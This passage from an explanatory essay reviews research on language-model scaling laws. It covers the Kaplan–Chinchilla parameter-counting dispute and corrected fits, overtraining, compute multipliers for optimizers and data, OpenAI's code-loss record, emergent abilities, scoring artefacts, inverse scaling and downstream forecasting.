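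Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the counting problem mostly by calculation. They used Hoffmann's formula to work out what exponent Kaplan's team would have found in models of up to about 1.6 billion parameters if the team left out the embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent each token and its position. The answer was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five tiny models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. In their approximation, embeddings make up half of a network with 20 million parameters and well under 1% of Chinchilla, so leaving them out matters mainly in the small models that forecasters measure.

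Kaplan's team left embeddings out of the parameter count because results for networks of different depths then fell on a single line. This made the count look correct, although it wasn't.

Sceptics of scaling laws can fairly cite this episode. Capable people measured carefully and still published a mistaken formula that fit closely, and others relied on it for expensive models. But the episode doesn't show that intuition would have done better. Hoffmann's team found the mistake by training over 400 models, and Porian's needed hundreds more to explain it. The best support for practitioners' habits is a remark by Kaplan and colleagues that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than the formula advised, which was closer to the later answer. But Kaplan's team attributed this to hardware constraints, so it's weak evidence that anyone had judged the split correctly.

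### Errors in the second fit

Hoffmann's paper had a mistake too. Two of its three methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, but the third, a fitted loss formula, implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper. They read each model's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour, then fitted the formula again.

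The program that searched for Hoffmann's constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the remaining error look small enough to accept. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault produced a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding caused a further error, since printing b as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.2849 inflates the training penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

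The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With them, the two sides of the condition for the best split are 0.0283 and 0.0275 for Chinchilla, so its balance of model size and data was almost exactly right. With the published constants, they are 0.0284 and 0.0457, which would mean that Chinchilla was also too big for its data.

The earlier example of doubling Chinchilla's compute also changes:

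| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Loss of Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss with doubled compute | 1.912 | 1.956 |
| Loss with quadrupled compute | 1.890 | 1.940 |
| Fall in loss from the doubling | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Fall in the reducible part | 9.9% | 11.6% |

Doubling computing power yields about a quarter less improvement than the published formula implies, even though both estimates use the same form of equation and data from the same experiments.

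The corrected formula also shows how much a bad split raises the loss. If a developer quadruples Chinchilla's compute and divides the increase by Kaplan's exponents, the loss is 1.9401, against 1.9396 for an equal division, a difference nobody could detect in practice. Gopher was much further from the best split because such small errors had accumulated over many increases in compute. The formula gives it a loss of about 2.00, which a well-proportioned model could have reached with roughly half the compute.

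### How firmly the data settle the split

The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the network designs listed beside them. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. They then distorted the counts deliberately. Multiplying them all by the same factor changed the ratio but left it roughly constant as compute grew. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio change with scale, and leaving out embeddings is much the same kind of error.

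The ratio is much less certain at larger scales. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The training text also matters. DeepSeek measured an exponent for model size of 0.578 on one collection of web text and attributed this to the text's high quality. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of the data.

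*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the most popular way of finding the split. For each compute budget, researchers train models of several sizes, plot loss against the logarithm of size, fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve isn't a parabola, and when a and b differ, one side is steeper, so the fitted lowest point is slightly off. Poorly centred experiments increase the error. On the published measurements for Meta's Llama 3 models, the method overestimated the best amount of text by about 60% compared with fitting the whole formula. At the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, that mistake would waste only 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, because loss changes little near the best split.

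Predicting the loss itself may be harder. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs, fitted Hoffmann's formula by the usual procedure, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. For a given target loss, the curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute required. (Near the irreducible loss, such factors correspond to small differences in loss. Starting from Chinchilla, 14 times the compute lowers the corrected formula's loss by only about 0.06.)

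This makes OpenAI's correct forecast for GPT-4 either more impressive or luckier, since it extended a curve at least a thousandfold. The curve had three constants to estimate rather than five, which may have helped.

Many published scaling laws also come without the information readers need to judge them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 19 came with analysis code, and 23 didn't describe how the researchers searched for the best fit. Of the papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, most had fewer than 50. The survey found no consensus on how far researchers can reliably extrapolate a scaling law. A reader needs to know about details such as warmup and embeddings to suspect that a published formula is wrong.

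### Why small models now get so much data

The compute-optimal split minimises loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It ignores the cost of using the model afterwards, which is about 2N operations for every token the model processes. If users will put T tokens through it, the total is:

Total compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

The second term makes a smaller network attractive even if its training is inefficient. The corrected formula shows what it takes to match Chinchilla's loss with fewer parameters:

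| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2 | 0.25 |

Halving the network costs 30% more in training and saves half the compute in use. The extra training pays for itself once users have put about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model. Halving it again is a much worse bargain, because the size penalty has grown so large that only an enormous amount of text can make up for it. (These figures assume that the formula still holds at more than a thousand tokens per parameter, far from the ratio it recommends.)

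Developers call this overtraining and do it deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes training far above 20 tokens per parameter as a way to get a small model that is cheap to run. According to Czech and colleagues, overtraining is typical of small and medium-sized commercial models, while companies still often train the largest model in a family near the compute-optimal split.

So the developer with four times Chinchilla's compute can reach nearly the same loss in two ways. If she doubles both parameters and text, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.940. If she keeps the 70 billion parameters and trains on four times as much text, it gives 1.944, and the model costs half as much to run as the larger one. To choose between them, she needs an estimate of how much people will use the model, which scaling laws don't provide.

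## When the training method changes along with the compute

Scaling laws assume a fixed training method, but companies usually change the network design, the optimizer and the mix of text between large training runs. Expertise would presumably help most with these changes, since practitioners spend much of their working time choosing methods.

### Improvements counted as compute

Researchers often express the value of a better method as a compute multiplier. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 50, the new method has a multiplier of 2. Actual compute times the multiplier gives effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. A company that doubles its compute and adopts a method with a multiplier of 1.5 has tripled its effective compute.

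Because loss falls slowly with compute, matching a small improvement in loss can take much more compute. Suppose the reducible loss under the old method is C^(−0.10), and a new method lowers it by 5% at every scale. To match that, the old method needs about 1.67 times the compute (0.95^(−10)).

Small multipliers also compound. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this took 82 steps and made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% per step. The contest measures time on fixed hardware, so some of the gain comes from doing the same arithmetic faster. Two of the most active contributors said in interviews that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

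All 82 steps were at one small scale, and a multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another. On logarithmic axes, a constant multiplier moves the loss line sideways and leaves its slope alone. If the new method has a different slope, the multiplier changes with compute. Take the same old method and an invented new one with a reducible loss of 1.1 × C^(−0.12), which starts out worse but improves faster:

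| Compute | Multiplier of the new method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 |

An engineer who compared the two methods only at 1 unit of compute would reject the better one. Training both at several sizes would show her the difference in slope, but it would take much more compute, and she would still be extrapolating.

### Rankings that change with size

By 2021 researchers had proposed many modifications to the Transformer, usually with experiments showing that they helped. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt many of them in one codebase at Google and compared them under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The study tested whether improvements carry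 over to other code and other tasks, so it bears only indirectly on scale. But if an improvement can disappear when someone else implements it, there is little reason to expect it to hold at a thousand times the compute.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten network designs at a range of sizes and found that the best design at one size could lose to another at a different size. The Evolved Transformer, which Google had found by automated search, beat the ordinary Transformer on some tasks at small sizes but lost its lead as the models grew. The ordinary Transformer improved most dependably with scale, though it was not always the best design for a given amount of compute. Most companies had stayed close to the ordinary Transformer anyway, so the field's caution was a better guide than many of its published results.

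Optimizers have changed too. For years nearly every large language model used AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter. Newer optimizers such as Muon adjust each layer's table of parameters as a whole, and their inventors reported that these optimizers reached the same loss with much less compute. In a forum debate about such gains, the reply *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* estimates that Muon reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.

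Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, where they carefully tuned every optimizer, including AdamW. The best newer optimizer had a multiplier of about 1.4 for models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Wen, Hall and colleagues attributed the higher claims partly to comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Some earlier researchers had also compared optimizers partway through training, when their ranking can still change as the learning rate falls.

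If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear well before models reached the size of today's leading ones. Yet the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Plain Muon became unstable at scale, so Moonshot's engineers had to add a step that limits certain numbers inside the network. The run shows that Muon can work at that size, but without an equally large AdamW run for comparison, nobody can say how much compute Muon saved.

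### How much past progress depended on scale

According to an earlier estimate, better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from other research that the untested ones added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

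They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that work through a text one token at a time, at several scales. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute, so its efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. When they extended the two curves to the compute of leading models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. That total depends on a long extrapolation and may be well off, but they measured the difference in slope, which means that the efficiency gain from better methods depends on the scale. Progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

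Better training text also has a multiplier. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of openly published training recipes and text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Losses on different training texts were not comparable, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, the improvement in text had a multiplier of 12.0 and the improvement in recipes had one of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44 over six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year.

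Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on network design mattered little. Training tends to break down or become impossibly slow as networks and chip clusters grow, and much design research has gone into preventing that. Small experiments can't measure this benefit because these problems don't arise at that scale. The gain from better text may also shrink for larger models. Filtering out poor text helps a small network a lot because it has little capacity, but a very large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

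Estimates for leading models are higher but rest on weaker evidence. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, from May 2025, estimates a yearly gain in effective compute of somewhat below threefold for loss alone, and 4.5-fold for tasks people care about, such as programming, because training after pretraining also improved. These are one observer's guesses, but Gundlach's result also suggests a faster rate at large scale.

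### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Practitioners can answer that some of their knowledge about scale consists of rules that work. The best example is hyperparameter transfer, which means using small models to choose the hyperparameters for a large one. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. A developer can try dozens of learning rates on a small model but can't afford to on the largest one, and the best learning rate for the small model is often far too high for the large one.

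The reason is fairly simple. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all n units in the layer before it. AdamW changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, however wide the layer is, and the changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. A single adjustment therefore shifts the sum by an amount proportional to n times the learning rate. If the layer becomes 32 times as wide, the shift is 32 times as large, which can wreck the training, so the developer should divide the learning rate by 32. If 0.01 was best at a width of 256, the rule gives about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. (The full method has different rules for the first and last layers, and also adjusts the random numbers that the parameters start from.)

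Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings for one with 6.7 billion, more than 160 times as large. The large model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only about 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. An outsider could not have guessed those settings, and an engineer who reused the settings from her small experiments without this method would have got them wrong.

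Such rules may also explain part of the trouble with optimizers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the rules to Muon and related optimizers. With the right rules, Muon kept a multiplier of about 1.4 over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but its advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong ones. This conflicts with the decline that Wen and colleagues measured over almost the same range. Neither group tested models close to the size of the leading ones.

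Hyperparameter transfer is real knowledge about scale, and more evidence against the strong version of the sceptical claim. But the theory deals mainly with width, and developers rely more on experiment for depth and length of training. The rules also keep a chosen method working properly as it is scaled up without showing whether a rival method would have overtaken it.

### OpenAI's loss record

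Outsiders rarely see how changes in compute and method combine at a leading company. OpenAI's chart of November 2026, which scores 13 models after pretraining on the same company code, is an exception. OpenAI stated some of the values in its text, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives four more:

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
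| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| o1 | late 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| A later model | 2026 | about 0.76 |

The four extra values come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 measurements and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The article also includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models.

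A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from about 40% to 47%. Converting that fall into effective compute is much harder, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. Suppose the reducible part falls by 11.6% with each doubling of compute, as in the corrected formula for Chinchilla. The fall then corresponds to about 13 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.50, and about 125 times if it is 0.65.

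Cotra and Denain, at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, a 7.1-fold acceleration that they call very striking.

The first of those rates averages over very uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, did better than o3 although it came out earlier. A chart by date mixes models of different sizes, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have preferred one with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the points then lay on a single curve, compute alone could explain the progress. If the newer models lay below the older ones' curve, the distance would show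 how much the method had improved.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. Suppose effective compute grows fourfold every year and the reducible loss starts at 0.40, again falling by 11.6% with each doubling. The loss falls by 0.087 in the first year, 0.068 in the second and 0.053 in the third, because the same percentage applies to a smaller remainder each year. Methods that improve by a constant factor each year don't change this pattern, since they only make effective compute grow at a higher constant rate. The yearly falls can get larger only if the growth rate of effective compute rises or a new method makes the curve steeper.

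How surprising the acceleration is depends on how fast OpenAI's effective compute was growing before it. At a given reducible loss, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so falling seven times as fast requires raising that factor to roughly the seventh power. If effective compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.2-fold, it would now have to grow 3.6-fold, which is quite ordinary.

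The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the earlier years were indeed that slow, because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers went on improving their methods. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends almost exactly then. In gw's account, once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements together and then use its spare compute in several quick increases. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, which is enough for a large training run of three to four months. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but faults METR for not discussing it as the default explanation.

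*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism under a possible limit on loss. If companies keep discovering better methods but can't use them in large runs, the unused improvements accumulate, and a company that is later free to use them can catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to the original trend. According to gw, OpenAI's technical difficulties had the same effect as such a limit.

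OpenAI's explanation, long-term research and investment in compute, is close to this one. The company gives automation a smaller role, though it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. If a backlog of delayed work explains the acceleration, the fall in loss should slow again when that work runs out. If AI is designing a growing share of each new model, the fall could continue or get faster. Less than a year after the bend, there is too little data to tell which is happening, and figures for the compute and method behind each model would help more than a few extra points.

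Part of the pattern may also come from how OpenAI measured it, as Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that would have scored 0.87 scores about 0.92 without being any worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the chart could understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the slow years look slower than they were. But a switch in 2024 can't explain the fall in 2026.

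Raschka suggests that some of the gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to include in the training text. Since OpenAI tests its models on code, training them on more of it would lower the measured loss even if they predicted other text no better. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given their training text, their loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability. It has not published a matching record for general text, which would help show whether the gains extend beyond code. But the mix is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

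If gw is right about what caused the acceleration, people at OpenAI were better placed than anyone else to foresee it, because they knew which improvements were waiting to be used and when the large run would start. But this was knowledge of one company's plans, which practitioners at other companies would have had to guess like any other outsider.

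## From lower loss to new abilities

An engineer who can forecast the loss of her company's next model still has to work out what it will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody could reliably predict a model's specific abilities, and their clearest example was arithmetic. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Anyone who plotted only the scores below 1% would have seen a flat line and had no reason to expect it to rise.

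In another of their examples, a Google model roughly doubled in size, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, and the share of its programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13%. The gains had been very small over the previous two orders of magnitude in size.

They agreed that lower loss goes with better results on average, so a company can expect a larger model to be more useful without knowing for which tasks. They also noted that people can ask a chatbot for anything, so a model may have abilities that its developers never thought to test, and better scaling curves can't remove this difficulty.

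### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. It follows that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of cases, including these:

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
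|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Doing better on word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In the last case, practitioners guessed wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context when given one example. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance while keeping the one-directional design. The jump came between the versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, the larger of which used roughly eight times the compute. PaLM differed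 from GPT-3 in other ways too, but it did not need the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

The thresholds in the table can change with a model's design and training. In one experiment, extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion. Shortly afterwards, other researchers got the same benefit in much smaller models of a different design. Better training text can also lower a threshold. Practitioners who know the scale at which an ability appears under one training method therefore can't assume that it will appear at the same scale under another.

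### All-or-nothing scoring

Many of these jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this objection with a simple model. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and an answer counts only if all ten steps are right. The model then succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

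| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

A rise in p from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the success rate, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts it from about 11% to 60%. Small test sets make early gains even harder to detect. On 100 problems, a model with p = 0.5 will most likely solve none, and a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

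GPT-3's progress in addition looks less abrupt when measured by the share of digits it gets right. If every sum had four digits and the model got each digit right independently, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole sums would correspond to 32%, 53% and 95% on single digits.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergence on the BIG-bench tasks relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two measures are among all the tasks,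 so the re-scored arithmetic is the stronger evidence.

Strict marking is often appropriate for users, though. A program with one wrong line may not run, and users will notice a change from 11% to 60% far more than the change in p behind it. To forecast that change, researchers still have to find the quantity that improves smoothly, measure it in small models and work out how it translates into success. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already found that on six tasks, small models assigned more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

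Some researchers think some jumps are real. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not consider the idea of emergence fully dispelled. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores but still reports discontinuous behaviour with continuous measures.

### The forecast of GPT-4's coding score

The scoring objection also suggests a way to make forecasts. If success has probability p^L, where L is the number of steps, then:

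−log(success) = L × (−log p)

When each step is a token, −log p is the model's loss on that token. If this loss falls as a power law in compute, −log(success) does too, and practitioners know how to extrapolate power laws.

OpenAI used this form for GPT-4. The test was HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, and the pass rate of a problem is the share of attempts that produce working code. The company's staff fitted the following curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

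average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded a prediction for each group before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before training began. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Four of the other five predictions were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

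This forecast of an ability was recorded in advance and extended over about ten doublings of compute, so it is evidence against the middle version of the sceptical claim, which says that practitioners can't make such forecasts. However, the researchers used only problems that the small models solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because they needed to estimate each model's pass rate to fit the curve. The method can therefore show how fast a rare success will become common, but it can't forecast an ability that the small models show no trace of. More attempts help to some extent, since a model that seems unable to solve a problem may solve it once in ten thousand tries.

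### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

A multiple-choice question looks like an easier case, because the model only has to pick one of a few answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the subject with a larger group, and found that this format makes prediction harder. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score one step at a time:

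1. The model gives the right answer some probability, out of all the text that could come next.
2. The researcher divides this by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right answer's share among them.
3. The option with the largest share counts as the model's choice, and the model scores 1 if it is right and 0 if not.

They tested five families of models and measured how closely the result of each step correlated with training compute on each question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions at the first step, about 40% after the second, and even fewer after the third. They saw similar patterns on the other benchmarks.

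The relationship weakens because the second and third steps depend on the wrong answers. Here is an invented question with four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of wrong answer A | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Probability of wrong answer B | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of wrong answer C | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
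| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because it has also learned that people write things like answer A. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so a forecaster needs to know how every option's probability will change to predict the score.

As one remedy, the 2023 paper proposed replacing all-or-nothing marking with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that this did little to restore the link with compute, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. They suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately, but didn't know whether it would work. For a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities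 of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Extending a curve can also fail because the curve changes direction. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11 after checking the results on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The winning tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

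In one winning task, hindsight neglect, the question is whether somebody was right to accept a bet. David, for example, has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5. On average the bet costs him 46.70 dollars, so he was wrong to take it, even though he happens to win. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Small models score at about chance. Larger ones follow the pattern in the examples, where the answer always matched the outcome, and get the question wrong. From about 10²² FLOP, their accuracy fell below chance.

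Larger models failed on other tasks for different reasons. They were more likely to correct a spelling mistake in a sentence they were asked to repeat exactly. Some consistently rounded a number to two decimal places when asked for two significant digits.

Forecasts that extended these declines would soon have been wrong. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about 4.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the original contest. Performance still declined with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it improved. When the researchers put a single solved example in front of each question, performance on the remaining four tasks also either stayed flat or recovered. GPT-4 later did well on hindsight neglect, and OpenAI cited this result as evidence that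 some abilities remain hard to predict.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier task that distracts the model. A small model can do neither, a medium-sized one does the easy task and gets the wrong answer, and a large one can ignore the distraction. They call this speculative and did not test it. The explanation fits hindsight neglect well, but it can't be used to calculate how large a model has to be before its accuracy recovers.

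These reversals are directly relevant to the sceptic's question because 4.5 times the compute is only slightly more than a quadrupling. PaLM was also trained on different text, so compute may not account for all of the difference. Performance often recovered only to the level of the smallest model. The opposite reversal also occurred in a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, where models first improved with size and then got worse.

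Inverse scaling hasn't disappeared since. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68% on these problems, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54%. Choosing problems because large models failed them exaggerates the gap, but the pattern appeared in four model families.

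### How often scores follow a curve

The inverse scaling tasks came from a contest that rewarded people for finding exceptions, so they don't show how common exceptions are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines 46 tasks that an earlier study had used to argue that scores are predictable. Performance improved smoothly enough to forecast from the model's loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve or had no trend.

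Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed clearly different trends in the two studies. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer options per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% therefore depends partly on how researchers set up their experiments, and it could rise as methods improve, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge.

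Researchers at Apple soon reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments, and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from compute, without going through loss. Their formula has the same form as OpenAI's for GPT-4:

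−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first subtract the score expected from guessing. If guessing gives 25%, a score of 40% counts as (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%. With an invented exponent α of 0.3, the formula predicts that a model that solves 10% of the problems would solve 15% with twice the compute and 22% with four times as much.

They fitted the constants to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. They found that predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss was less accurate, because the errors of the two steps add up.

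The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training method and the ratio of text to parameters constant, while the study of 46 tasks used models trained on several different text collections. Krajewski and colleagues also left out of the fit any run that scored within 5 points of guessing, because those results were too noisy. Like OpenAI's choice of coding problems, this excludes the range in which an ability first appears. For a task that smaller models can already partly do, a practitioner with a series of small runs can predict quite accurately how well a model will do with four times the compute. The middle version of the sceptical claim is therefore partly wrong, but it still holds for abilities that haven't appeared in any small model.

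### Forecasts from many models at once

Most people can't train 130 models, but an outsider can look up the scores of models that others have trained as easily as an engineer can. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used the scores of about 100 public models. A model's scores on different benchmarks are related, so a few numbers can summarise its general ability. Families of models differ in how efficiently they turn compute into that ability, but a single curve can cover them all once the method adjusts for this. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from small models alone. Scores on simple benchmarks also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps.

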